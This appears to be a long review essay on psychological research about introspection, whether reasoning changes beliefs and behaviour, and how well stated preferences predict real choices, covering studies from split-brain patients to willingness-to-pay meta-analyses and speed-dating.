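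Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux (1978) showed a teenage patient known as P.S. a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The shovel went with the snow, but his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not received the snowy scene. Gazzaniga later argued that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of whatever a person does.

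Newell and Shanks's objection doesn't apply here. The researchers knew why P.S. had pointed to the shovel because they had supplied the cause, and his explanation left it out. Gazzaniga described similar answers from other patients. But such patients are few, their brains had been unusual for years before the operation, and the published record contains better descriptions of memorable answers than counts of how often patients said "I don't know". Surgeons now seldom perform the full operation, so a large replication is unlikely. The division may also be less complete than the classic accounts imply. Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017) found that two patients could report where a shape had appeared on either side, whether they answered in words or with either hand.

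The split-brain patient P.S. is the closest real example we have of Kurzban's uninformed spokesman. His case shows how easily someone can explain an action without access to its true cause, but not how often people with connected hemispheres lack that access.

### When people get their reasons right

In all these experiments, the true explanation was missing, trivial or hidden by a trick. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, gave people a fairer chance to explain their choices. Each participant made 100 choices, either between pairs of homes to rent or between pairs of films. Each option was described by nine attributes, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then said how much each attribute had influenced them, and the researchers inferred its actual influence from the choices.

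For a typical participant, the correlation between the two was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half of those choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at saying how they had combined the attributes, for example whether they had counted several equally. Between 35 and 47 percent described their method correctly, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing.

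Morris and colleagues then repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders, but in a way that favoured the outsiders. Each outsider saw all 100 of one person's choices and earned a bonus for working out how that person had made them. The choosers received no such bonus but were still clearly more accurate. So they weren't relying only on common knowledge about how people choose homes, or on watching their own behaviour. The correlation for homes surprised specialists. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict it, their average guess was 0.44. Senior academics guessed 0.32.

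Older research gave grounds for pessimism about whether people know why they act. *On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)* (2017) cites a 1972 study of stockbrokers that found a correlation of only 0.34 between what they said mattered and what did matter. Morris and colleagues think such studies underestimated people's self-knowledge by assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them together. Only 40 percent of the participants in their own research did so.

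However, their task made it easy to be accurate. It listed every attribute in a table, and the instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing. The table didn't list motives such as impressing friends. Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less accurate about social choices, because they may not want to know or admit what influences them. Their findings refute the claim that people generally can't report their reasons, but they provide much less evidence about the motives that Pinsof and Kurzban have in mind.

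### From "wrong about why" to "wrong about what"

Suppose the learner says "I open the app because I want to speak Chinese", but really comes back for praise from friends. Concluding from this that they don't want to speak Chinese takes several steps, and the experiments support only the early ones.

| Step | Support from these experiments |
|---|---|
| Something the person does not mention influenced the choice | Strong for memorised words and for the presence of other witnesses; disputed for the stockings |
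| The person would still miss it if someone asked carefully and they had reason to be accurate | Mixed; the shoppers denied it when asked, but Morris and colleagues' participants were often accurate |
| The influence was something the person wanted, not an accident of the situation | Almost none; nobody wants the stockings on the right for being on the right |
| The person keeps pursuing it when circumstances change | None; the experiments looked at single choices, or at many choices of one kind |
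| The person does not also want what they say they want | None |

The witnesses to the seizure come closest to having a hidden motive. Perhaps they were afraid of looking foolish if it turned out to be nothing. But someone can hold back out of embarrassment and still want the victim to be safe, just as the learner can want both to be praised and to learn Chinese.

People's preferences often survive choice blindness, in which they accept a false report of what they prefer. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked, then showed them some of their ratings altered by three points. Participants missed about 41 percent of the changes. But when the researchers explained what they had done and asked for the original ratings, people gave the altered rating only 3 percent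 of the time. In a study in Singapore, people's preferences did shift towards the faces they thought they had chosen, but the shift lasted only minutes.

Political opinions can shift for longer. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found that people who accepted a reversed answer as their own had moved towards it a week later, and had moved further if they had also argued for it. This suggests that the arguments people make up can influence what they later believe. The new opinion came from the experimenters, so the shift doesn't suggest a hidden motive. It fits better with some people having had no settled opinion to begin with, just as the learner may have had no settled goal.

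We also can't infer from an incomplete explanation that reasoning played no part in a choice. Someone might spend a week comparing flats in a spreadsheet, view the best three, and take the one they saw in sunshine. If they don't mention the sunshine, their explanation is incomplete, but they still used the spreadsheet to rule out forty other flats. Nisbett and Wilson similarly concede that people in their own studies may often have been right that something else mattered more than the factor the researchers had varied.

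### A test with something at stake

Researchers can't easily settle this by swapping things people care about, because someone who accepted one job would notice if the contract were for another. They could instead adapt Morris and colleagues' method by offering six months of free tuition to several hundred people who say they want to learn a language. Each person would choose between many pairs of courses and receive one of their choices at random. The courses would differ in weekly hours, how many past students can now hold a conversation, and whether friends receive updates on the learner's progress.

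The choices would show how much the updates matter to each person. Participants would then privately estimate how much the updates had mattered to them, with a bonus for accuracy, and outsiders would guess from the same choices. If participants were no more accurate than outsiders, Nisbett and Wilson would be right about a choice that matters. Half the participants could first practise paying attention to their own thoughts, a kind of training that *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025) discusses. If the practice made their reports more accurate, the others had probably overlooked reasons they could have noticed.

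*On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)* suggests a way to detect influences that people wouldn't admit to. An employer might believe in treating men and women equally but unconsciously prefer men. If two CVs differ only in the applicant's sex, the employer can see that this is why the man seems preferable, and discounts it. If one applicant also has a doctorate and the other a business degree, the employer can't tell why the man seems preferable, and keeps choosing him whichever degree he has. Likewise, a learner with a hidden wish for praise should be indifferent between two courses that differ only in whether they include updates, but favour the one with updates when the courses also differ in other ways.

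To show that people are wrong about what they want, the researchers would also have to tell each person what their choices had revealed, and offer them a course that has no updates but teaches twice as well. Some would keep the updates and still be pleased six months later, even though they had learned little. These people may well have wanted admiration more than the language. Those who switched would have been wrong about why they chose the first course, but not about wanting to learn.

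## Does explicit reasoning change what people believe and do?

Someone can know exactly why they open an app every evening and still be unable to argue themselves out of it. The claim that explicit reasoning is rationalisation is mostly about whether reasoning can change what people believe and do. If it seldom can, thinking for longer or hearing better arguments should make little difference to people's beliefs and actions. Researchers have tested this with puzzles, jam tastings, canteen receipts and conversations about conspiracy theories, and the results depend a great deal on the task.

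### Right the first time

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. On the usual account, 10 cents is System 1's answer, and anyone who says 5 cents has noticed the mistake and used System 2 to correct it.

Psychologists test this with the two-response method. Participants first answer a problem within a few seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, which leaves them little chance to work anything out. They then see the problem again and can take as long as they like. If people solve such problems by correcting an initial mistake, most of those who end up right should have been wrong at first.

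Bago and De Neys's *Fast logic?* (2017) reported four experiments on reasoning puzzles. According to the British Psychological Society, slow thinking rarely overruled a wrong first answer, and people more often found the logical answer straight away. Their *The Smart System 1* (2019) reported seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem, in which many of those who solved it had already done so under pressure. *The smart intuitor* found that cognitive capacity predicted correct first answers (a correlation of 0.44) better than it predicted later corrections (0.22), so clever people seem to do well on these puzzles mainly because their first guesses are better.

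This only partly supports the claim that explicit reasoning is mostly rationalisation, because a good first guess may depend on reasoning the person did years ago. For example, someone who has solved many equations may see at once that 10 cents can't be right.

Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick (2023) also doubt that most correct answers are intuitive, as the philosopher Nick Byrd explains in a summary of their paper. But their results don't make deliberation look much better. In 59 studies with more than 72,000 participants, many people stuck to the wrong answer even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it.

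### Thinking longer in the wrong direction

Suppose you meet someone from a room of 95 accountants and 5 poets. The person wears a velvet scarf and quotes Keats, a description that fits poets four times as often as accountants. The odds that you have met a poet are 5 × 4 to 95 × 1, or 20 to 95, a probability of about 17 percent. Most people would say "poet", because they give more weight to the description than to how many poets and accountants are in the room.

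In *Thinking in Vain* (2026), Jérémie Beucler and colleagues gave 151 people problems like this. They used AI language models to measure how strongly each description suggested one group or the other, so they could vary the stereotype and the numbers separately. Most participants gave the stereotype far too much weight. The researchers explained people's choices, confidence and speed with a model in which the mind gathers evidence until it has enough to favour one answer.

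More thinking may not help, because it corrects for random slips but not for a consistent bias. In a simple version of this idea, each thought independently points to the right answer 60 percent of the time, and people go with the majority of their thoughts. They will be right 65 percent of the time after three thoughts and 75 percent after eleven. But if they weigh the evidence so badly that each thought is right only 40 percent of the time, they will be right 35 percent of the time after three thoughts and 25 percent after eleven.

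Beucler and colleagues then combined data on 2,428 people from other reasoning studies. Among highly biased participants, those who thought longer were not much more likely to correct a wrong first answer. Longer thinking mostly helped people who were less biased to begin with, according to a blog post about the research, *When fast is right and slow is wrong (rethinking intuition and deliberation)* (Beucler and De Neys, 2026).

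These participants chose how long to think, so those who took longer may just have been more confused. Experiments that make people try harder avoid this problem. Beucler and De Neys report that telling people to stop and think improves their answers only slightly, and that paying them for correct answers also does little. In one such experiment, Benjamin Enke and colleagues (2023) offered students in Nairobi more than a month's income for correct answers. The students took about 40 percent longer to answer, but their answers improved very little or not at all.

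People may still half-notice their mistakes. When researchers ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, though it was Noah. Beucler and De Neys found that people who gave this answer were less confident of it than of their correct answers to ordinary questions, even when they had to reply quickly. Sirota, Juanchich and Holford (2023) argue in *Rationally Irrational* that someone who detects an error still has to decide whether to correct it, and may choose not to. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA-JTF3*, a proposal for an experiment in several countries, cites recent research in which feedback and motivation to be accurate encouraged people to correct themselves. The students in Nairobi were well motivated, so perhaps they also needed someone to tell them which answers were wrong.

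In other research on Wason's card task, in which people choose cards to test a rule, their reasoning looks more like rationalisation. Michel and Peters (2020) describe how people choose quickly and often wrongly, then spend most of their time thinking about the cards they have already picked. Jonathan Evans and Peter Wason (1976) gave participants a supposed solution and asked them to explain it. Participants justified wrong solutions as confidently as correct ones.

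### Jam, posters and the cost of giving reasons

Thinking about the reasons for a judgment can even make it worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to taste and rate five strawberry jams. Before rating them, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their degree subject. The ratings of the students who wrote about their degree had a correlation of 0.55 with those of trained tasters, compared with 0.11 for the students who had analysed the jams.

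In a second study, 243 students chose between university courses. Those who analysed their reasons and those who evaluated every feature of every course both agreed less with expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons draws people's attention to the wrong features, and that evaluating everything makes the options seem more alike than they are.

Newell and Shanks, who defended the shoppers in the stockings study, also criticise the jam study in *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* (The MIT Press Reader). Most of the students tasted all five jams before giving reasons, so they may have mixed up their memories. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, though that sample is too small to show much. It is also odd to call a student's liking for a jam mistaken because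 an expert prefers another.

Timothy Wilson's group avoided that last problem in a study of posters (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993). Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first explained their preferences were less satisfied with their choice three weeks later. The psychologist Nalini Ambady found a similar effect when people rated teachers from ten-second videos. They did much worse if they had to spend a minute listing reasons for each rating. These experiments support the jam result but don't repeat the jam study, whose striking finding came from only 49 students and still needs a large direct replication.

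A bolder claim, that people choose better after a distraction, has replicated poorly. Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues argued that this happens because the unconscious mind weighs complex information better than conscious thought does. In one of their studies, 60 percent of people chose the best of four imaginary cars after solving anagrams, compared with 25 percent of those who had thought about the cars. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, looked for conditions that would reproduce the effect and reported further failures. In a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60 percent chose the best option whether they thought, solved puzzles or answered at once.

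The jam study counts against the claim that explicit reasoning is mostly rationalisation, although it is usually cited as evidence against reasoning. If the students' reasons had only justified feelings they already had, writing them down would not have changed their ratings. But the ratings changed, and in the poster study people who gave reasons took home different posters, though reasoning improved neither the ratings nor the choices.

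### Five people and four cards

Mercier and Sperber told ProSocial World (2018) that people reasoning alone are unlikely to correct their mistaken intuitions. Their argumentative theory predicts that people will do much better when they argue with one another.

Wason's card task is a good test because it has a right answer. To check the rule about vowels and even numbers, people have to turn over the A and the 7, but most leave out the 7. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) found that 9 percent of students working alone solved it. Among groups of five or six, 70 percent solved it if they discussed it from the start, and 80 percent if the members had first tried it alone. Later studies found smaller improvements, from 9 percent to 50 in one and from 20 percent to 63 in another.

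In Moshman and Geil's study, some groups must have worked out an answer that none of their members was likely to find alone. A group is more likely than an individual to include someone who knows the answer, but that explains only part of the groups' advantage. If 9 percent of people can solve the task alone, the chance that a group of five includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38 percent. For a group of six it is 43 percent.

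Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier (2014) found that argument mattered more than confidence in changing people's answers to puzzles. They gave people written arguments against their answers, with no sign of how confident the writer was. Many who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and hardly anyone switched to a wrong one. In group discussions, the person with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even if someone else was more confident. Many of those convinced could then solve similar problems alone.

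*Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argument* reports that in six studies, every sample, including managers and psychologists of reasoning, underestimated how much discussion would help. They did so even after someone had explained the answer to the task, or after they had solved it in a group.

Discussion may do less when nobody can prove anyone else wrong. In a dictator game, one side decides how to divide money with another side that has no say. In *Deliberation in group decisions*, people made such decisions alone, then in groups, then alone again. Discussion made the groups' choices more moderate, especially when groups mixed selfish and unselfish people, but the effect did not last once people decided alone. They may have been going along with the group, whereas someone who sees why the 7 matters has learned something they can use again.

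### What students bought for lunch

A philosophy class that asks students to give up meat is a harder test of reasoning than a puzzle, because solving a puzzle requires no sacrifice. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) describes such a class at the University of California, Riverside. Eric Schwitzgebel expected it to fail. He and Joshua Rust had found that ethics professors behave no better than other professors, on measures ranging from answering students' emails to stealing library books. Ethics professors were more likely to call eating meat wrong, but reported eating it about as often. Schwitzgebel's co-authors, including Peter Singer, the best-known philosophical advocate of vegetarianism, expected the class to work.

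Half of the students read an article against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. The other half did the same with an article about giving to charity. Afterwards, 43 percent of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the second. The researchers also obtained receipts for 13,642 purchases by 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that were meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group.

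The experiment had weaknesses. The researchers couldn't fully randomise the groups, and every teacher who led a discussion about meat was a vegetarian. The researchers had also sent students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and the two groups were equally unlikely to use them for a vegetarian meal. Only a third of the students used the vouchers, but the researchers had planned this test from the start. The students may also have replaced some meals with snacks, which would show up in the receipts as less meat.

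*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a second trial that answers some of these doubts. The teachers had varied diets, and only half of the students saw a film with footage of factory farms. Among students who took the classes, meat fell from 51 to 42 percent of the larger purchases, but it did not fall among students who hadn't taken them. The receipts came from only 113 students in the classes, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The film made no clear difference to students' opinions, which changed even when the teacher admitted to eating meat.

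Students were probably responding to more than the argument. At the end of each class, they could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, and the share who did ranged from 5 percent in one class to 79 percent in another. In one room, a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. This fits Haidt's view that people often change their minds because their friends have.

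The effect on eating can last, though we don't know how often it does. Andrew Jalil and colleagues taught economics students about meat's effects on the climate and health. In an early report, the students ate less meat at first but had nearly returned to their old habits by the end of the year. After following students for longer, Jalil and colleagues (2023) concluded that the reduction lasted three years.

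A fall of seven or nine points still means that most purchases were the same as they would have been without the class. That is consistent with the view that reasoning seldom changes behaviour, but a ten-page article and an hour's discussion did change hundreds of lunches.

### Arguing with a machine

Many psychologists think people believe conspiracy theories to satisfy a need, such as feeling in control or special, so argument is unlikely to change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that believers had never heard a good reply to their own evidence. They asked 2,190 believers to describe a theory and the evidence that convinced them. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a short written conversation.

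Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. It also appeared among people whose beliefs were deeply entrenched. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the AI's claims as true, 0.8 percent as misleading and none as false.

The conversations worked about equally well when Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they were talking to a human expert, so the result doesn't depend on a special trust in AI. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that the AI still persuaded people when it wasn't friendly, but not when it had to argue without facts and evidence. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, found that the method also works on theories that have survived for centuries.

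But people can also follow arguments to false conclusions. When Thomas Costello, Kellin Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed an AI model to argue for conspiracy theories, it raised belief in them about as much as it lowered belief when instructed to argue against them. Participants could not easily check what the AI told them. In Sperber and Mercier's example, a hunter who doubts that the herd went north can look at the tracks, but someone at a keyboard can rarely inspect the evidence about an assassination.

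These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that arguments only justify beliefs people hold for other reasons. They are weaker evidence that arguments change what people do, because the researchers mostly measured what people said they believed or intended to do.

### From a changed mind to a changed habit

Someone can be persuaded and then carry on as before. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) studied this by combining 47 experiments in which researchers had changed people's intentions, for example to exercise or use condoms, and then checked what people did. They expressed the changes as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much individuals typically vary.

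On average, intentions changed by *d* = 0.66 and behaviour by *d* = 0.36, a little over half as much. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average person in the persuaded groups ranked above about 75 percent of people in the comparison groups on intention, and above about 64 percent on behaviour. Intentions had less effect when people had little control over the behaviour, or when they did it often enough in the same place to form a habit. The learner opens the app on the same sofa at nine o'clock every night, so a change in intention is likely to have less effect there too.

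Some of the change in behaviour may not have come through intentions. A course that persuades people to exercise may also introduce them to a running partner, who then prompts them to run.

Peter Gollwitzer's if-then plans are meant to help people act on their intentions. A learner who wants to practise more might decide that "if it is ten o'clock on Saturday, I will ring my tutor". The plan ties the action to a particular moment, so that when the moment comes the person can act without deciding again. A minute of explicit reasoning can therefore change behaviour by setting up an automatic response. Salamon thinks people seldom take this kind of step unprompted.

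Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) found an average benefit of *d* = 0.65 across 94 tests of such plans. Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer (2024) reviewed 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. Plans worked better when they had an if-then form, and when people rehearsed them and were already keen on the goal.

These averages may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish a trial when the plan worked. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) compared published trials of nudges, a broad group of methods that includes planning prompts, with all the trials run by two American teams that advise governments. The nudges changed behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the published trials and 1.4 in the teams' trials. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that selective publication explained most of the difference.

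Large field trials of planning also give mixed results. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011) invited employees to free flu vaccinations at work. Leaving a space in the letter for people to write down a date and time raised vaccination from 33 percent to about 37 percent. But when Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2018) asked gym members to choose the days and times they would exercise over the next two weeks, it made no difference, although most members thought planning was helpful. Writing times on a calendar is weaker than rehearsing an if-then plan, and exercise has to be repeated, whereas a vaccination takes one visit.

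### How biased reasoners can still learn

Both sets of findings could be true of the same person. Someone who defends a view badly on one occasion may hear fifty objections to it over the next few years. Suppose each good objection has a 5 percent chance of changing their mind, and each bad one a 1 percent chance. The chance that they have changed their mind is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 percent, after fifty good objections, compared with 39 percent after fifty bad ones.

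Someone watching any one of these arguments would almost certainly see a stubborn person making excuses, but over several years good arguments would still have had a large effect. This calculation assumes that people consider each objection afresh and never change back, which is too optimistic. People may repeat the same reply until they no longer listen, or avoid friends who disagree. And if most of the arguments someone hears are bad, even a small chance of accepting each one means they will probably accept some over time.

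Differences between people help for a similar reason. Someone biased towards their own answer is usually not biased towards yours, so they can see your mistake more easily. Mercier and Sperber's theory requires only this and some willingness to yield to a good argument. This way of correcting mistakes would fail in a group whose members all share the same bias, because none of them would want to look for the flaw.

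A single good decision can also keep having effects. Someone may reason well for ten minutes in January, set up a monthly transfer to a savings account, and never think about it again. Their reasoning causes every later transfer, but anyone who studied their choices in June would see only that they hadn't cancelled the transfers.

### When to stop and think

Deliberation helps most with problems where people can recognise the right answer once they see it, such as Wason's card task. It also helps when someone else supplies missing facts, as in the conversations about conspiracy theories, or when people only have to decide once, as with a vaccination appointment. It helps less when people go back over the same evidence with the same bias, as Beucler and colleagues' most biased participants seem to have done. Listing reasons can do harm when people are judging from a taste or an impression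 they struggle to put into words.

Most real decisions mix these. The learner can work out with a calculator that ten minutes a day won't be enough for Mandarin, and a friend can check the sum. Judging whether they would enjoy lessons with a particular tutor is more like judging the jam. They would probably find out more about that from one lesson than from an evening listing the tutor's good and bad points.

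### How seldom is seldom?

Almost everyone in this dispute thinks reasoning sometimes changes what people do, so it matters how often. The experiments can't measure this, because researchers chose the puzzles, articles and conspiracy theories used in them. Researchers could get a better estimate by following a few hundred people through ordinary life. Several times a day, an app would ask each person about a choice they were about to make, such as whether to buy something, answer a message or go to the gym, and what they felt like doing. On a random half of these occasions they would then act at once, and on the rest they would first think it over for five minutes.

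If thinking changed what people did on only one occasion in a hundred, the claim that reasoning is mostly rationalisation would be close to the truth about daily life. One in five would be far too often to say that thinking seldom changes what people do. The researchers would also have to ask people a month later which choices they regretted, since the jam study suggests that thinking can change a choice for the worse.

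A second experiment could test whether people respond to the quality of an argument or only to the attention. Several hundred learners with long streaks would each receive a message about their progress. One group would get the State Department's figure for Mandarin and a calculation of how many years it would take at ten minutes a day. A second group would get an equally long and stern message with a bad argument, such as that the app can't work because its mascot is an owl. A third would hear only that a friend was disappointed in them. If the calculation led many more people to book a tutor or choose an easier language over the next six months, their reasoning would have changed what they did. If the friend's disappointment worked just as well, and the calculation worked no better than the bad argument, Haidt would have the better explanation.

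## Do stated preferences predict choices?

Duolingo's users said they would pay to practise with a real person, then turned the chance down. The blog post *Choice-Preference Divergence* describes a similar, imagined exchange in which someone tells a researcher they would pay $100 for a product, then awkwardly declines to buy it for $90. The post concludes that surveys of preferences are "basically meaningless", because people show what they value only through actions that require them to give something up.

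But a wrong answer can still be informative if the error is consistent. If bathroom scales always read five kilos too heavy, you can subtract the five kilos, but you can't correct a reading from scales that are right on average and vary by ten kilos from one morning to the next. So we need to know how large the errors in people's answers are and how consistent they are. Researchers have measured this in detail in two areas, money and romantic partners.

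### What people say they would pay

Hypothetical bias is economists' term for the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Crane (2018) explains in *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to spend* that this gap mattered to lawyers after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, because they had to put a price on cleaning up the damage. Nobody sells clean coastline, so they couldn't look up a market price. To test how far people's answers can be trusted, researchers run experiments with things they can sell. They ask what people would pay, then compare the answers with what the same people or others pay with real money.

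*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) tested the common belief that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two or three. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) and *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) later combined many more studies. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2019) covered only consumer products. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reviews 50 papers.

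| Review | Evidence | Stated amount divided by real amount |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 comparisons from 28 studies | Mean 2.60, median 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu | 132 studies | Average of almost 2 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 115 comparisons from 77 studies | Average of 1.21 |
| *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* | 159 comparisons from 50 papers | Mean 3.2, or 1.79 when pooled statistically |
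| Atozou and colleagues | 462 comparisons from 87 studies | Mean 2.11, median 1.41 |

The means are higher than the medians because a few experiments found very large gaps. If five experiments found ratios of stated to actual payment of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 8, the median would be 1.4, but the 8 would raise the mean to 2.64. Murphy and colleagues' ratios ranged from 0.76, where people paid more than they had said they would, to 25.08. In a typical experiment people overstate by about 40 percent, but occasionally they overstate by much more.

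Familiarity with a product may explain some of this variation. Murphy and colleagues mention one study in which people roughly predicted what they would pay for a pint of strawberries, and others in which people overstated what they would pay for a hunting permit. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that people overstated more for expensive and specialist products, which they buy less often.

The true gap may also be larger than these figures. Wuyang Hu, who co-wrote the 132-study review, pointed out to Crane that the "real" payments also came from experiments, and that people sometimes knew someone was watching.

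### Asking better questions

One remedy is to make it in people's interest to answer honestly. A researcher selling a mug can ask people to write down the most they would pay, then draw a price at random. Anyone who wrote at least that much has to buy the mug at the price drawn. Someone who values the mug at $6 does best by writing $6, because if they write $10 they could have to pay $9, and if they write $3 they could miss a chance to buy it for $4. Economists call such a question incentive-compatible.

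This works for mugs but not for coastlines. When researchers have nothing to sell, they can try other methods, and Crane reports how much of the gap each one removed in Penn and Hu's analysis:

- Warning people that respondents usually overstate, and asking them not to, removed 41 percent. Economists call this cheap talk.
- Convincing people that their answers have consequences removed 95 percent.
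- Asking people how certain they were of their answers, and adjusting for their doubts, removed 99 percent.

The last two figures probably overstate how well the methods work. They come largely from comparing studies that used a method with studies that didn't, and those studies differ in other ways. The certainty question also requires researchers to choose how sure respondents must be, and they have sometimes chosen the cut-off that made the survey match the real payments. Atozou and colleagues' figures are more modest. In studies that used some correction, the median ratio was 1.08 and the mean 1.42, compared with 1.58 and 2.52 in studies that used none. So a typical corrected survey is only 8 percent too high, but some are still far off.

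The form of the question may also matter. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options, such as saying yes or no to a given price, than when they had to name a price. For the same stated amount, real payments were between 42 and 66 percent higher with choices, depending on the statistical model. Penn and Hu also found that choices helped. But for consumer products, Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, which infer what people would pay from their choices between products, overstated that amount more than asking people directly. We don't yet know which format is best in general.

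### Putting a wrong answer to use

Suppose a language app could offer an hour with a human tutor, which would cost it $15 to provide, or a pronunciation course, which would cost it $3. On average, users say they would pay $25 for the tutor and $8 for the course. Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to their studies that predicts real payments from stated ones:

ln(real) = 0.199 + 0.498 × ln(stated) + 0.046 × (ln(stated))²

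Here ln is the natural logarithm.

- For the tutor, ln(25) is 3.219, so the right side is 0.199 + 1.603 + 0.477 = 2.279. That corresponds to a real payment of about $9.76.
- For the course, ln(8) is 2.079, so the right side is 0.199 + 1.036 + 0.199 = 1.434. That corresponds to about $4.19.

At face value, the survey suggests that tutoring is more profitable, making $10 an hour against $5 a course. After the adjustment, the company would lose about $5 on every hour of tutoring and make about $1.20 on every course. If it had dismissed the survey as meaningless, it would have had less reason to prefer either. But the curve comes from experiments on other goods, so the company should also sell a few hundred of each and work out its own correction.

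The adjustment is possible because stated and real amounts rise together. The curve accounts for 83 percent of the variation in real payments, measured on a logarithmic scale. However, the stated values ranged from 8 cents to $301, and almost anyone can tell a cheap good from an expensive one, so the fit doesn't show that a survey can predict which of two people will pay more for the same good.

### Nine to thirteen dates

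A harder test of stated preferences is whether they predict how individuals differ. Eastwick and Finkel (2008) used speed-dating to test this in *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited*. They asked 163 students how much looks, earning prospects and personality mattered to them in a partner. Each student then went on 9 to 13 short dates, rated every date on these qualities, and said how attracted they felt. From these ratings, the researchers could work out how much each quality had mattered to each student.

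Beforehand, men gave more weight to looks than women did, and women gave more weight to earning prospects. In practice, looks predicted romantic interest about equally well for men and women (correlations of 0.43 and 0.46), and so did earning prospects (0.19 and 0.16). UT Austin's *Review of Research Calls Into Question Sex Differences in Face-to-Face Mate Preferences* (2013) describes a later meta-analysis that similarly found looks mattered more to men than to women when people judged strangers' profiles, but not once they had met.

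Individual students' answers also predicted very little. Of 72 correlations between what students said mattered and what had mattered on their dates, two were significantly positive and one was significantly negative. If the answers predicted nothing, we would expect three or four to reach significance by chance. The students weren't answering at random, because they gave similar answers a month later.

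Other researchers suspected that ordinary speed-dating events hide a real effect of stated preferences on attraction. In *Mate preferences do predict attraction and choices in the early stages of mate selection*, Li, Yong and colleagues (2013) had people meet some partners of low status or low attractiveness, whom they might not meet at an ordinary event. Stated preferences then did predict attraction.

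Zhao, Sidari and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Speed-Dating and Simulation Data Explain the Discrepancy Between Stated and Revealed Mate Preferences* that if someone judges a partner on many qualities at once, no single quality can matter very much. They simulated daters who followed their stated preferences exactly. The measured effect of a stated preference for one quality fell from 0.210 when these daters considered two qualities to 0.023 when they considered 25. Among 1,145 real speed-daters in Australia, stated preferences had a detectable effect for four of nine qualities (kindness, intelligence, confidence and creativity), and the largest effect was 0.050. Eastwick and Finkel's sample of 163 students was therefore too small to show that stated preferences are useless, though the study does rule out a large effect for the three qualities it covered.

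### Ideals and partners in 43 countries

Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues later ran a study big enough to detect small effects, *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (2024). They asked 10,358 people in 43 countries how desirable 35 qualities were in an ideal partner. Participants then rated their own partner on the same qualities or, if single, the person they would most like to be with. They also said how they felt about that person.

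The closer the person came to a participant's ideal, the more the participant liked them, with an effect of 0.37, which can be read like a correlation. But most people want someone loyal and supportive, so much of this match doesn't reflect individual taste. The effect fell to 0.19 when the researchers removed what people generally want, and to 0.11 when they also accounted for how well the person fitted the average participant's ideal. For single qualities, the average effect was 0.04. The largest was 0.13, for being religious, which some people want very much and others don't want at all.

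People are fairly good at saying what makes a partner desirable to almost everyone, but much worse at saying what they in particular will like. Eastwick and colleagues estimate that individual ideals may explain 2 to 4 percent of why someone is drawn to one person more than another, beyond the effects of some people being widely appealing and some being easy to please.

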